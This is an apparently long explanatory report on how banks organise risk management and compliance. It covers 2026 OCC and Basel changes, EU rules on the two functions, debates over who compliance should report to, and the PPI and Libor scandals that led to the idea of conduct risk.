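Inflation doesn't explain the OCC's new $700 billion threshold either, since $50 billion in 2014 is worth only about $70 billion in 2026. The OCC has made a judgement about which banks can do serious damage. Bankers do have a fair complaint that thresholds fixed in dollars catch more banks as prices rise. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026) reported that two of their trade associations had asked the Federal Reserve to index its own thresholds.

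TD's American banks would probably fall outside the standards, because the OCC has capped their assets at $434 billion. Their case is awkward for both sides, since the standards applied to them for years without preventing the money laundering, yet a bank far below $700 billion still did a great deal of harm. Regulation YY, which the OCC can't change, would still require the parent company of a bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank to have a CRO.

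The OCC also withdrew its guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC rescinds recovery standards for larger banks* (2026). In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on checking models, the kind of work that had gone wrong at JPMorgan. They excluded generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because these are new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out those risks themselves.

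### A higher bar for criticising judgement

The rule that the OCC and FDIC adopted in August 2026 may matter more to risk managers than the threshold does. It governs when examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal instruction to fix a problem. Examiners now need either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice that has caused, or could cause, material financial harm (Mondaq, *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, 2026). The definition of harm covers capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, which is every component of a bank's supervisory rating except management.

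If an examiner finds that a bank's risk committee receives vague reports and rarely questions them, the examiner can criticise this formally only by showing how it could do material damage to the bank's finances. Otherwise, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or show to its board, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026). But an examiner who finds a batch of incorrect loan agreements can issue a formal criticism without proving any financial harm, because the agreements break the law.

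The rule therefore leaves supervisors freer to criticise poor compliance than poor judgement. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, concludes that the rule gives banks more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. Supporters can reply that the rule would have directed examiners to Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, which plainly threatened its finances. But it would also have made it harder for examiners to object to the bank's weak oversight in 2019, when the bank was still small and profitable and the problem would have been easiest to fix.

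The OCC has also proposed treating some breaches of law more lightly. The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision rules* describes a plan to focus supervisors on "substantive" violations, those that matter most to the bank or its customers, and to handle "technical" ones separately. One wrong figure in a loan agreement might be a technical violation, but if the same mistake led the bank to overcharge a thousand customers, it would surely be substantive.

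The Federal Reserve's proposal on money laundering follows similar reasoning. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, supervisors would take significant action only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Follows (To A Degree) FinCEN And Other Banking Agencies* (2026). Supporters want banks to concentrate on their riskiest customers rather than on technical compliance. Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, refused to vote for the proposal. He objected that the new standard was undefined and "may have unknown effects" on the Federal Reserve's ability to check banks' programmes, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Proposes Rule To Mostly Align With FinCEN’s Proposed Anti-money Laundering* (2026).

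These proposals come close to an official tolerance for breaches. In 2008, the Federal Reserve thought it unsuitable for banks to set such a tolerance for themselves. Under the proposals, however, supervisors would decide which failures to pursue, and a bank that left known errors uncorrected would still be breaking the law. Barr's objection is strongest here, because a bank can't tell which failures count as "systemic" and may be tempted to assume that its own don't.

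The Federal Reserve has also narrowed supervision by removing damage to reputation from its definition of compliance risk. The Basel Committee's 2005 definition included it. Supporters of the change argue that examiners had used reputation to push banks into dropping lawful but unpopular customers. But a compliance officer who objects to selling a retired teacher a risky bond can no longer cite the supervisor's concern for the bank's reputation when no rule forbids the sale.

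Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, defended its changes before Congress on 1 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Touts $64 Billion in Freed Capital, GENIUS Act Rule* (2026), he estimated that the changes had freed $64 billion of bank capital. He also warned that the OCC would act against banks with weak money-laundering controls, and said it had recently imposed the largest civil penalty in its history.

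## Two functions in the 2015 Basel principles and in EU law

While American regulators were making a chief risk officer compulsory for large banks, the Basel Committee was revising its governance advice for banks worldwide. It had first published this advice in 1999 and had updated it in 2006 and again in October 2010, after the financial crisis. The 2010 version had a principle on the risk management function and the chief risk officer, but none devoted to compliance.

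In 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, reviewed how banks governed risk and found that they still had to improve. That review prompted the Basel Committee's next revision of its corporate governance guidelines, according to Guerdon Associates' *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes revised international Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2015). The Committee asked for comments on a draft, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2014), by January 2015 and published the final version, *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), that July. The final version has thirteen principles. Principle 6 covers risk management, and Principle 9 covers compliance, which had not had its own principle before. The Committee placed both functions in the second line.

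### Finding new risks and checking old rules

The Basel Committee's *Principle 6* (2015) makes risk managers responsible for identifying material risks, including "emerging" ones, and for measuring how much the bank could lose from them. They also develop the bank's risk limits and set up a system that warns when the bank breaches them. The Committee wants risk managers to influence and, when necessary, challenge decisions that create material risk.

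Compliance staff have different duties. The Basel Committee's *Principle 9* (2015) makes them responsible, "among other things", for ensuring that the bank acts with integrity and follows the law and its own policies. They advise directors and managers on the rules, teach staff about them, monitor whether people follow them, and report what they find. The Committee did not ask them to look for emerging risks in general, or to challenge a decision because it was dangerous.

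Suppose a bank has lent €300 million against 60 seaside hotels, and insurers stop renewing flood cover for half of them. If a flood destroys a fifth of the uninsured hotels and their owners can't repay, the bank could lose about €30 million. No law requires the bank to check that the hotels have flood cover. A risk manager following Principle 6 should notice insurers pulling out of similar towns, and object to the next hotel loan before the cover lapses.

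A compliance officer may discover the same problem by testing the loan files. If the bank's own policy requires insurance on every hotel it lends against, the officer will find that the certificates are missing, probably some months later. If the bank has no such policy, the officer will find nothing wrong.

The contrast is less sharp in the Basel Committee's guidance on compliance alone. The Committee expects compliance staff to look ahead too, by assessing new products and new kinds of customer before the bank takes them on. But they are looking for ways the bank might break a rule, so they would still miss the uninsured hotels.

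The Basel Committee also seems to have worried that a risk department could make everyone else careless, an effect that Pernell and colleagues later called organisational licensing. The Committee tells risk managers to get lenders and traders to examine their own risks critically, and not to rely only on the risk department's surveillance.

### Better protection for the CRO

The heads of compliance and risk management also have different standing with the board. The table draws on the Committee's February 2026 draft, which keeps the 2015 principles largely intact and presents them alongside the guidance from the 2005 compliance paper.

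| | CRO | Head of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reporting line | The board or its risk committee | Senior management |
| Contact with directors | Regular, and possible without executives in the room | Direct access when necessary, and a yearly meeting "may also be useful" |
| Dismissal | Needs approval from the board or its risk committee | The bank tells its board and supervisor, and gives reasons |
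| Public announcement of removal | Yes | Not required |
| Pay | Approved by the board | Must not depend on the business line overseen |

The head of internal audit is treated nearly the same as the CRO. The board approves the audit head's pay, and the bank must publicly announce the audit head's removal. The head of compliance is the easiest of the three control-function heads to remove without publicity.

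The board should approve the appointment of all three, so a chief executive can't simply appoint a friend as head of compliance. But Paul Moore complained about being dismissed from HBOS, and the posts he said he held were in compliance and money-laundering reporting, so the 2015 protection for CROs would not have covered him.

The Committee did not explain the difference. The 2015 principles followed a crisis in which risk functions had failed, so the Committee probably focused on strengthening those functions and left most of the detail on compliance to its existing paper.

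The principles also do not assign compliance to a particular board committee. A systemically important bank, one whose failure could damage the whole financial system, must have a risk committee of directors. The 2014 draft included compliance risk among that committee's subjects, but the 2026 compilation lists credit, market, operational and reputational risks and not compliance. The Basel Committee says it did not change existing policy in 2026, so it had probably dropped compliance from the list by July 2015.

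The risk committee may still oversee compliance, because the list only gives examples and the committee covers "all relevant risks". The Basel Committee also recommends a separate ethics and compliance committee, and lets the board assign compliance to its audit committee instead. A bank could reasonably choose any of the three. The hotel loans would go to the risk committee, while the missing certificates might go to the audit committee, so the Basel Committee asks those two committees to share information.

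### The consolidation of 2026

By early 2026 the Basel Committee had 76 current guidelines and papers on sound practice, the oldest from 1979. In February it sorted the material into 13 modules and cut it by about 75%, removing text it said was outdated, duplicated or overtaken by later standards. The governance chapter, CGO10, also absorbed the 1998 framework on internal control. The compliance chapter is IAC20.

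IAC20 keeps most of the 2005 guidance but has eight principles instead of ten, because the Committee merged the three on senior managers into one. Rodolfo Apreda had complained in 2007 that the three overlapped. The Committee also dropped an opening reminder from 2005 that supervisors must be satisfied that banks follow effective compliance policies and that managers correct failures (Basel Committee).

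Draft CGO10 makes a small change to the purpose of compliance. In 2015, ensuring integrity and obedience to the rules was one of the compliance function's responsibilities "among other things", but in the draft it is the function's "main role". Under the draft, a head of compliance who wants to object to a lawful but unfair product has a slightly weaker text to cite, although "integrity" still gives some support. The Committee probably didn't intend this effect, since it said in its press release that it did not mean to introduce new expectations (Basel Committee, 2026).

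The Committee conceded that some chapters might not match every member's current views, because it was compiling guidance written over several decades. It gave no examples, but the treatment of reputation is a plausible one. Both chapters still treat damage to a bank's reputation as something the bank should manage, while the Federal Reserve, a member of the Committee, has removed reputation from its own definition of compliance risk.

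The comment period closed on 26 June 2026. In November the Bank of Japan (2026) announced that the Committee had finalised the consolidated guidelines and was consulting on a related technical amendment. Under the plan published in February, the old papers stay on the Committee's website unchanged but are no longer current guidance.

### How EU law made the functions compulsory

The Basel principles have no legal force, but the European Union has put both functions into binding law. It did so first for investment firms, which advise clients on securities or trade on their behalf, and for banks that provide the same services.

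In 2006 the European Commission adopted Directive 2006/73/EC on how investment firms should organise themselves. It covered compliance in Article 6 and risk management in Article 7.

Article 6 required every firm to have a permanent and effective compliance function that worked independently, with a named compliance officer and access to all relevant information. Compliance staff had to advise the people who served clients and monitor whether the firm's procedures kept it within the investment rules.

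Article 7 was less strict, requiring every firm to have policies for identifying and managing its risks, but an independent risk management function only if that was proportionate to the size and complexity of its business. A small firm could do without one if it could show that its policies worked.

This is roughly the reverse of the American position, where Regulation YY requires a CRO but only guidance covers how banks organise compliance. The difference probably comes from the purposes of the two laws. The EU directive is meant to protect clients, and even a firm with five employees can ruin a client with bad advice. Regulation YY is meant to protect the financial system, which only a large bank can endanger.

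When the EU overhauled its investment rules in MiFID II, the Commission moved the rules on the two functions from a directive, which member countries have to put into their own laws, to a regulation, which applies to firms directly. Regulation 2017/565 has applied since January 2018. Article 22 covers compliance and Article 23 covers risk management, but only compliance is compulsory for firms of every size. The regulation also strengthened the compliance officer's position. The firm's management body (the EU's term for its board) appoints and replaces the officer, and the compliance function reports to it at least once a year.

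Banking law developed in the opposite order. Article 76 of the capital requirements directive, adopted in 2013, required banks to have a risk management function independent of the business. Its head had to be an independent senior manager, could go directly to the directors who supervise the executives, and could not lose the job without those directors' approval. Article 76 did not give the head of compliance similar protection.

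In 2024, the EU extended the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit through a revision known as CRD VI, which member countries had to apply from January 2026. A head of compliance at a European bank is therefore harder to dismiss than the Basel guidance requires.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes more detailed rules and guidance for EU banks. In late 2026 it published new guidelines on internal governance to replace those of 2021, partly because of CRD VI. The guidelines are not legally binding, but banks must make every effort to follow them. According to *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, they take effect two months after the EBA publishes them in all the EU's languages.

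### When one person may hold both posts

Suppose an investment firm in Lisbon has 12 staff. It advises 300 clients, holds none of their money, and does not trade for itself. Its compliance officer reads 60 of the 1,200 recommendations the firm makes each year, at two hours each, and spends another 480 hours on training, complaints and reports. Somebody also has to consider what the firm could lose if a client sued, its computers failed or its biggest clients left. If that takes 300 hours, the two jobs together take 900 hours, about half of one person's working year.

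The firm may give both jobs to the same person, and the MiFID II regulation might not require it to have an independent risk management function at all. The more important restriction is that this person shouldn't also advise clients, because she would then be checking her own advice. The regulation waives this restriction if the firm can show that it would be disproportionate and that the compliance function still works. A firm with three employees might be able to show both, but one with 12 would find it harder.

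Article 76 as revised requires independent senior managers with distinct responsibilities for risk management, compliance and internal audit. It makes an exception where the nature, scale and complexity of a bank's activities don't justify separate people for risk management and compliance. A Frankfurt bank with €400 billion in assets, 2,000 people in risk management and 900 in compliance couldn't plausibly claim that exception, so it would need a separate senior manager for each of the two functions.

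The hard cases are in between, such as a savings bank with €3 billion in assets and 250 staff. It could probably use the exception, provided the person it chooses has no conflict of interest and has the skills and time for both jobs. But suppose that, as head of risk, she has estimated the losses on a new mortgage for self-employed borrowers. A year later, as head of compliance, she has to find out whether staff checked those borrowers' incomes. If they didn't, her estimate was too low, so she has a reason not to look very hard. The bank could ask its internal auditors or an outsider to do that review.

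Internal audit has to stay separate so that someone can check the work of a person who heads both risk management and compliance. CRD VI does not let a bank of any size combine audit with either function. The EBA's 2021 guidelines likewise allowed smaller banks to combine risk management with compliance, but not to combine either with audit. A&O Shearman's list of the main changes in the 2026 version of the guidelines doesn't mention this rule.

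The Basel Committee's draft leads to a similar result less directly. A footnote lets the CRO of a smaller bank hold a second post if the roles are compatible and don't weaken checks and balances. Its example is a CRO who also leads on one risk, which could presumably be compliance risk. CGO10 has no such footnote for the head of compliance, although IAC20 keeps the leeway that the 2005 paper gave compliance staff in smaller banks.

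Neither the EU nor the Basel Committee sets a size above which a bank must have two people. Unlike the fixed American thresholds, the European test therefore doesn't get stricter with inflation, but the savings bank can't be sure it has passed until its supervisor agrees.

### Did the three lines become a form to fill in?

In its 2013 final report, *Changing banking for good*, the British parliamentary commission that questioned James Crosby about HBOS concluded that the three lines model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. The commission said that responsibilities had become blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the business, and that much of the system had turned into box-ticking. The Basel Committee still made the model part of its governance principles in 2015.

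The complaint about status is an argument for strengthening the second line, and the Committee's protections for the CRO partly address it. Box-ticking is harder to fix with more guidance, because each new requirement gives a bank something else to document.

Suppose a bank keeps a register of 400 risks. Every three months a business manager rates each one green, amber or red, and someone in the second line reviews the rating. If one person does all 1,600 reviews a year and has 1,600 hours for them, each review gets an hour. That is enough time to check that the manager has filled in every box, but rarely enough to learn whether a green rating should be red. Auditors can confirm that the reviews were done on time without finding out whether the ratings were right.

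Supervisors know about this danger. According to Starling Insights, a publication on culture and supervision in banking, the Committee warns in its draft guidelines that regulatory compliance alone "does not necessarily guarantee that risks are contained". Silicon Valley Bank's directors made this mistake when they treated supervisors' criticisms as a compliance exercise.

The usual answer to complaints about form-filling is proportionality, which means asking less of smaller and simpler banks. The Basel Committee lets the details of the three lines vary with a bank's size, complexity and risks, as long as everyone's responsibilities are clear. The bank with 400 entries in its register could cut the list to the 40 that might seriously hurt it, which would give the reviewer ten hours for each.

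The EBA's work in 2026 is an example of proportionality in practice. CRD VI requires each senior manager and head of a control function to have an individual statement of duties, and the bank to have a "mapping" that shows how these duties fit together. The EBA's draft guidelines on these documents drew complaints that they were too prescriptive and went further than the law. A&O Shearman report that the EBA dropped a detailed minimum list of the mapping's contents from the final version. The EBA also let banks make small updates without full board reapproval, and eased the requirements on EU branches of foreign banks according to the risk they pose.

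Proportionality helps the savings bank, which would otherwise pay for a structure it doesn't need. But it is a weak response to the parliamentary commission's concerns, which were mainly about large banks, because those banks get the least relief from it. TD Bank had all three lines of defence and still did little about its own auditors' warnings.

The EBA also expects the new documents to cost banks little, because banks already have the information. But a mapping that a bank assembles from old job descriptions will help only if someone uses it to look for work that nobody is doing, which is one of its purposes.

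A mapping of duties may not reveal work that somebody is assigned but has no time to do. Under the final guidelines, a person with two roles in the same firm needs only one statement. The EBA also dropped its draft suggestion that statements could indicate how much time each role should take. When HSBC's American subsidiary gave its head of compliance a second job, a mapping would have shown both posts as filled, but an estimate of the hours might have revealed that one person couldn't do both.

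## Whether compliance should report to legal, to risk or to the chief executive

If a bank has a separate head of compliance, she usually reports to the chief executive, the chief risk officer (CRO) or the general counsel, who runs the legal department. The Basel Committee's guidance allows all three. American rules do too, according to *The Rise of Risk Management in Financial Institutions* by Baxter (2019), a former general counsel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He finds that many bank examiners wrongly think the rules favour the CRO.

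Who compliance reports to matters most when it objects to something profitable. Suppose a company that exports used cars pays a bank £3 million a year in fees and interest. Over six months, the company receives £45 million from firms that have never bought a car from it. When a compliance officer asks why, the company sends invoices that list the same car four times. The bank reports its suspicions to the authorities, as the law requires. The bank may still be free to keep the account, and the head of corporate banking wants to keep it.

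| Compliance reports to | Who hears the objection first | Who can close the account if the business refuses |
|---|---|---|
| General counsel | General counsel | The general counsel, if keeping the client would be illegal; otherwise the chief executive |
| CRO | CRO | The CRO, if the client is outside the bank's risk appetite; otherwise the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Chief executive | The chief executive |

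The head of compliance can also go to the board, but she is unlikely to do that often over a single client. So a lot depends on how her boss sees the problem.

### Three bosses and one car exporter

The general counsel can say whether the bank would commit a crime by keeping a customer's account open. If he decides it would, that should settle the matter. He can also investigate under legal privilege, which lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, so staff may speak more freely. Privilege doesn't cover the customer's payments, and a routine compliance report doesn't become privileged because a lawyer reads it.

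But the general counsel also defends the bank. If prosecutors are already asking about similar clients, he may worry that closing this account will look like an admission. The compliance officer wanted to know whether the bank should keep the client, but the general counsel may also ask whether it could defend doing so. If the law is unclear, the head of corporate banking may treat a good legal argument as reason enough to keep the client.

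The CRO's staff may know that the bank has also lent the exporter £20 million, and that two other customers receive money from the same firms. The CRO can cut the exporter's credit limit while the bank decides. McKinsey's *A best-practice model for bank compliance* favours integrating compliance with operational risk partly for these reasons, and partly because business managers then don't have to complete two sets of risk assessments. McKinsey sells banks advice on such reorganisations, and its article gives no figures on whether they reduce breaches.

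The danger is that the CRO treats the exporter like a loan. If he estimates a 5% chance of a £40 million penalty, the expected cost is £2 million, which is less than the £3 million the client pays. By that reasoning the bank should keep the account, but the board has no power to accept money laundering, however profitable the account is. The CRO may also consider the exporter trivial compared with a possible £90 million loss on loans to small firms.

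Baxter points out that the CRO will probably appraise the head of compliance and set her pay. Baxter expects the two to take the same side in disputes with the lawyers. This could help her if the CRO shares her doubts about the exporter, but if he doesn't, she has to go over the head of the person who decides her bonus.

A head of compliance who reports to the chief executive can make her case herself, as an equal of the head of corporate banking. McKinsey compares this arrangement to internal audit's and thinks it raises compliance's profile, but warns that compliance then needs stronger coordination with operational risk. Without it, she might not hear about the £20 million loan. The lawyers and risk managers also have less reason to support her, and the chief executive has to answer to shareholders for the lost £3 million.

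A bank can avoid some of these problems by letting the head of compliance close accounts herself, whether she reports to legal, to risk or to the chief executive. Giving her that power would probably affect the exporter more than changing whom she reports to.

### India tries the auditors

India's central bank has changed its rules on the compliance officer's place in a bank several times. It introduced the post in 1992, after a committee on bank fraud recommended it. In 1997 it told banks to give the job to the general manager in charge of audit and inspection, who would report directly to the bank's chairman and managing director.

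Having inspectors advise the branches was attractive because they already visited them and knew the rules. But an inspector who tells a branch that it may accept a car exporter as a customer, and later inspects that branch, has to criticise his own advice to find fault with that decision.

A group of bank directors suggested in 2002 that the compliance officer should report to the secretary of the board, according to Excellence Enablers, an Indian governance consultancy. The Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance function in banks* (2006), a draft for comment, completely separated compliance from audit, citing a "serious conflict of interest". Following the Basel Committee's paper, it allowed banks to put compliance inside operational risk.

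The central bank complained in the same draft that its inspectors kept finding breaches and that compliance had not received enough attention. These complaints do not necessarily show that the 1997 arrangement had failed, because the central bank also said that most banks lacked a comprehensive compliance structure, policy and manual, which would have caused trouble whoever was in charge.

The Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance functions in banks and Role of Chief Compliance Officer (CCO)* (2020) is much stricter about reporting lines. The chief compliance officer must report directly to the chief executive, the board or a board committee, which seems to rule out having the CRO or general counsel as the only boss. If the officer reports to the chief executive, the board's audit committee must meet the officer alone every quarter. The officer serves at least three years, and the bank can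 remove them early only in exceptional circumstances and with the board's approval.

These rules protect the person who objects to the car exporter, but they don't let that person make the final decision. In the 2006 draft, the central bank wanted the chief compliance officer to approve every new product. Under the 2020 rules, a chief compliance officer who sits on a committee may only advise it. This keeps the officer from having to defend the committee's decisions later, but it also lets the committee keep the client despite the objection.

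### How large banks left the legal department

McKinsey describes the traditional compliance department as largely an enforcement arm of the legal department. After the financial crisis, many large banks moved compliance out of legal. Tahyar (2019), in *First Thing We Do, Let’s Exclude All the Lawyers*, wrote that almost all large American banks had put it within risk, while most smaller ones kept it within legal, but she cites no survey for this. The law firm Shearman & Sterling agreed in 2021 that compliance had usually left legal and now reported separately, but did not say that it had moved to risk. Bowman (2018), in *Time For Banks To Realign Legal, Risk And Compliance Teams*, thought large institutions had concluded that legal, risk and compliance should all be separate.

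They agree that compliance left the lawyers, then, but not on where it went.

HSBC has used parts of all three arrangements. From 2007 its top compliance officer in North America was also the region's general counsel. By the time of its settlement in December 2012, the bank had separated compliance from legal and given it a direct reporting line to the board. JD Supra reported that prosecutors counted this among the bank's improvements. *DPA for HSBC Elevates the Compliance Officer Position* (2012), from the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics, called the split the main news in the settlement and urged other companies' directors to study it. The society has an interest in such changes because it represents compliance officers, who gain status when they no longer work for lawyers.

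HSBC did not completely separate compliance from legal. On the day of the settlement, it announced that Robert Werner would become head of financial crime compliance, reporting to the chief risk officer but remaining accountable to the chief legal officer, according to *HSBC appoints head of financial crime compliance*. The bank later gave one executive, Pam Kaur, the title of group chief risk and compliance officer, as HSBC's *Obligations of senior financial officers* shows.

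HSBC also gave its group compliance department direct oversight of all its compliance officers worldwide, Compliance Week reported, and this change probably mattered more than either reporting line. David Bagley had told the Senate that he lacked the authority to make HSBC's companies follow its standards, and reporting to a different boss in London would not have given him that authority.

JPMorgan moved compliance away from its general counsel. Its new chief compliance officer, Cynthia Armine, was to report to the bank's two operational heads, according to Global Legal Post's *Bank boosts compliance independence from legal*. She took the job in January 2013 and left after a year (*JP Morgan loses head of compliance*). JPMorgan later combined compliance, conduct and operational risk under one name, which appears in an executive's job title in SIFMA's profile *Jeremy Bell*.

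Barclays gave its chief compliance officer a seat on the group executive committee, according to Compliance Week's *All HSBC articles*. That is a more senior position than the one the compliance society praised at HSBC, where the head of compliance had become one of the top 50 executives. Some observers of the Senate's HSBC investigation wanted chief compliance officers to sit on the board, according to *US banking reports put compliance in the spotlight*. A board seat would give them more influence, but they would share responsibility for the strategy they were supposed to check.

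Baxter says that certain chief legal officers didn't object to compliance leaving the legal department because they expected compliance to attract blame. He thinks this served their own interests and not the bank's.

### Tahyar's defence of the lawyers

Margaret Tahyar, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, blames bank supervisors for much of the change. She argues that they distrust lawyers and privately pressed banks to move compliance into risk, without the public consultation that a formal rule would require. Some supervisors also tried to keep banks' lawyers out of meetings with examiners.

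Tahyar's best public evidence is the OCC's proposal of January 2014, which would have put legal departments in the first line of defence, alongside the businesses that earn revenue. The OCC dropped the idea after banks and lawyers protested. Tahyar found the proposal especially strange because American lawyers have to pass an exam and follow binding ethics rules, and can lose their licences if they break them. Compliance officers and risk managers need no licence. In her view, supervisors were only giving risk managers the independence that lawyers already had.

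Tahyar also thinks the separation makes it easier for bank staff to look for the legal answer they want. If the lawyers tell the head of corporate banking that keeping the car exporter is too dangerous, he can ask the compliance department, where a former lawyer may read the rule differently. Risk managers and auditors can do the same when they want a stricter answer. Compliance departments also hire consultants who, she says, give what amounts to legal advice without a lawyer checking it.

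Baxter has a related complaint about how supervisors divide the work. The Federal Reserve defines legal risk and compliance risk separately, but one mistake can cause both. In 2008 he advised that the law allowed the Federal Reserve to take nearly 80% of the shares of AIG, an insurer, in return for a rescue loan. A shareholder sued, and the first court disagreed with Baxter, though its ruling was set aside on appeal. If he had been wrong, the Federal Reserve would have had a contract it couldn't enforce and would also have broken its own statute. Both problems depend on what the statute means, so it makes little sense to give one to the lawyers and the other to the compliance department.

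### The case for keeping compliance away from legal

Supervisors reasonably worry about a department that both restrains the business and defends it. Shearman & Sterling, which has an interest in a larger role for lawyers, acknowledges that this dual role concerned some regulators. It adds that regulators may have found compliance staff more willing to hand over documents.

Baxter replies that a bank's lawyer represents the whole organisation, not its executives, and can therefore exercise independent judgement. That is the lawyer's duty, but it doesn't remove the conflict in the exporter's case, because the organisation has an interest in not creating evidence against itself. Even a lawyer who ignores the chief executive's wishes may therefore prefer a cautious memo to a frank one.

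Privilege makes this harder for supervisors. Tahyar says that American banking agencies have long claimed privilege doesn't apply to them and that several law firms disagree, but that most banks waive it for their supervisors anyway. If so, privilege protects a bank mainly from prosecutors and private plaintiffs. But Baxter has seen examiners treat each refusal to share privileged material as a hostile act. Examiners get on better with compliance officers, who sometimes speak privately to the examiner in charge when a business executive won't listen. In the exporter's case, that conversation could be the most effective objection anyone makes. A lawyer would find it much harder to have, because she owes the bank confidentiality.

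Firms can shop around for lawyers too, as Lehman did to get its legal opinion on Repo 105. A rule that only lawyers may interpret the law would not have stopped Lehman.

Tahyar is right that a bank needs one final answer on what the law means. She wants the departments to coordinate more closely and the general counsel to make the final legal judgements, but she doesn't ask for compliance to move back under the general counsel. A bank could do what she proposes whether compliance reports to the CRO or the chief executive. The general counsel would decide whether the law allows the bank to keep the exporter, and someone else would decide whether to keep it.

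### How much the reporting line affects results

Most claims about compliance reporting lines are opinions from people with something to gain. According to figures Tahyar cites, in 2018 around 61% of financial institutions planned to increase their compliance budgets and 46% of large banks planned to hire more compliance staff. These figures don't show whether banks with one reporting line break the law less often than banks with another.

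The closest research on this question is a study by Aebi and colleagues, which found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis. But it measured shareholders' returns, which are a poor guide to compliance because a bank can profit from laundering money until it is caught.

The individual cases don't settle the question either. HSBC hired many more staff and left risky businesses around the time it separated compliance from legal, so nobody can tell how much the separation helped. TD Bank already had separate officers for the two functions, but its compliance still failed.

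A proper study would compare many banks before and after they changed the reporting line, and could not rely only on the breaches that banks find themselves. If one bank commits 100 breaches and finds 80, while another commits 200 and finds 40, the second records half as many breaches despite committing twice as many. Researchers could instead count breaches that supervisors or prosecutors discover, but these are rare and often come to light years later.

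A board can learn about its own bank more quickly by asking every quarter how many accounts compliance wanted to close, how many are still open, and who decided to keep them open. At HSBC Mexico, the open accounts would have included hundreds that the bank had already agreed to close.

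## Conduct risk and the personal accountability of senior managers

A better reporting line helps compliance staff press an objection only if someone thinks it is their job to object. In two scandals at British banks in the 2000s, neither compliance nor risk management stopped behaviour that hurt customers or markets. Regulators responded with a new category, conduct risk, and later with a law that makes named executives answer for particular parts of a bank.

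The larger scandal was over payment protection insurance (PPI), which covers a borrower's loan repayments if they fall ill or lose their job. Banks sold it alongside loans and often added the whole premium to the debt. If a self-employed plumber borrows £10,000 for five years at 10% and the bank adds a £2,500 policy to the loan, the policy costs him about £3,190 with interest. If it excludes the self-employed, he can't claim when he runs out of work.

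The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards (2013), in *Changing banking for good*, found that senior executives had taken a "box-ticking approach to compliance". They followed their own reading of the regulator's detailed rules on payment protection insurance, but ignored the spirit of its requirement to treat customers fairly. A compliance officer who worked that way could confirm that a customer had received the right leaflet without considering whether the bank had treated the customer fairly.

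Risk managers had even less reason to object. If customers pay £100 million in premiums and collect £15 million in claims, the insurance is poor value for them but looks safe to anyone measuring the bank's own losses. Much of the pressure to sell came from the business side, where sales staff who missed their targets could lose their jobs. The commission found that some senior executives did not know how strong these incentives were.

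The banks went to court to argue that they owed no compensation under the regulator's general principles if they had followed its specific rules. They lost in 2011 and eventually paid customers about £38 billion.

### Libor

The London interbank offered rate (Libor) determined the payments on trillions of dollars of loans and derivatives. It was an average of banks' own estimates of what they would pay to borrow from each other. For US dollars, 16 banks each submitted an estimate. The four highest and four lowest were discarded, and the rate was the average of the other eight.

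Suppose a trader is due to receive three months' interest at Libor on $20 billion. If a colleague raises the bank's estimate by 0.08 percentage points, and it stays among the middle eight, Libor rises by 0.01 points and the trader's desk gains $500,000. Barclays' traders asked for changes like this, and the staff who submitted the estimates took their requests into account many times between 2005 and 2008, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator.

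During the financial crisis Barclays also submitted estimates that were too low, because a high estimate suggested it was struggling to borrow. On 29 November 2007 the employee responsible wanted to submit 5.50% for one-month dollars, when the market was offering 5.60%. His managers feared bad publicity, and the bank submitted 5.30%.

A Barclays manager told the FSA the following April that the bank had always been among the four with the highest estimates, which didn't count. That was wrong on at least one day, 17 March 2008, when Barclays cut its one-month estimate by 0.23 points and eight banks submitted higher ones, putting Barclays in the middle eight.

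Barclays staff reported problems with Libor to the investment bank's compliance department three times in 2007 and 2008, and the department failed to deal with them properly each time. In August 2008 it received a summary of an industry review of Libor but did not check the bank's own controls. It had played no part in the bank's reply to that review. The reply came from a manager who had been telling staff to lower their estimates.

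Barclays did not consider submitting Libor estimates a significant risk, and had no specific controls over the process until December 2009. Its traders knew exactly how much they would gain if the rate moved by 0.01 percentage points, a measure that risk managers also use. But a market risk model normally treats interest rates as outside the bank's control, so it does not show when the bank's own staff are moving them. When the Financial Services Authority asked three managers who was responsible for controls on the desk that submitted the estimates, they gave three different answers, and none accepted responsibility.

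The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had also paid too little attention to Libor. *FSA publishes its internal audit report* attributes the regulator's overly narrow focus to the demands of the financial crisis and to the fact that contributing to Libor was not a regulated activity. The FSA eventually fined Barclays £59.5 million for breaching general principles on care, control and market conduct, rather than a specific rule about Libor.

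### Defining conduct risk

Conduct risk is the risk that a firm's behaviour harms customers or markets, even if it breaks no specific rule. From 2011, the FSA used the term more narrowly, for the risk of poor outcomes for consumers. Its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), preferred each firm to define conduct risk for its own business.

The European Banking Authority instead defines conduct risk as the risk of losses to the bank from supplying financial services inappropriately. A bank that uses this definition may not see PPI as a problem until it expects to pay compensation, whereas a bank that defines conduct risk as harm to customers would see a problem as soon as the plumber buys his policy.

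Regulators have good reason to let firms define conduct risk themselves, because a mortgage lender and a currency dealer can harm people in very different ways. But this also allows a bank to define it as the chance of a fine, which is just compliance risk.

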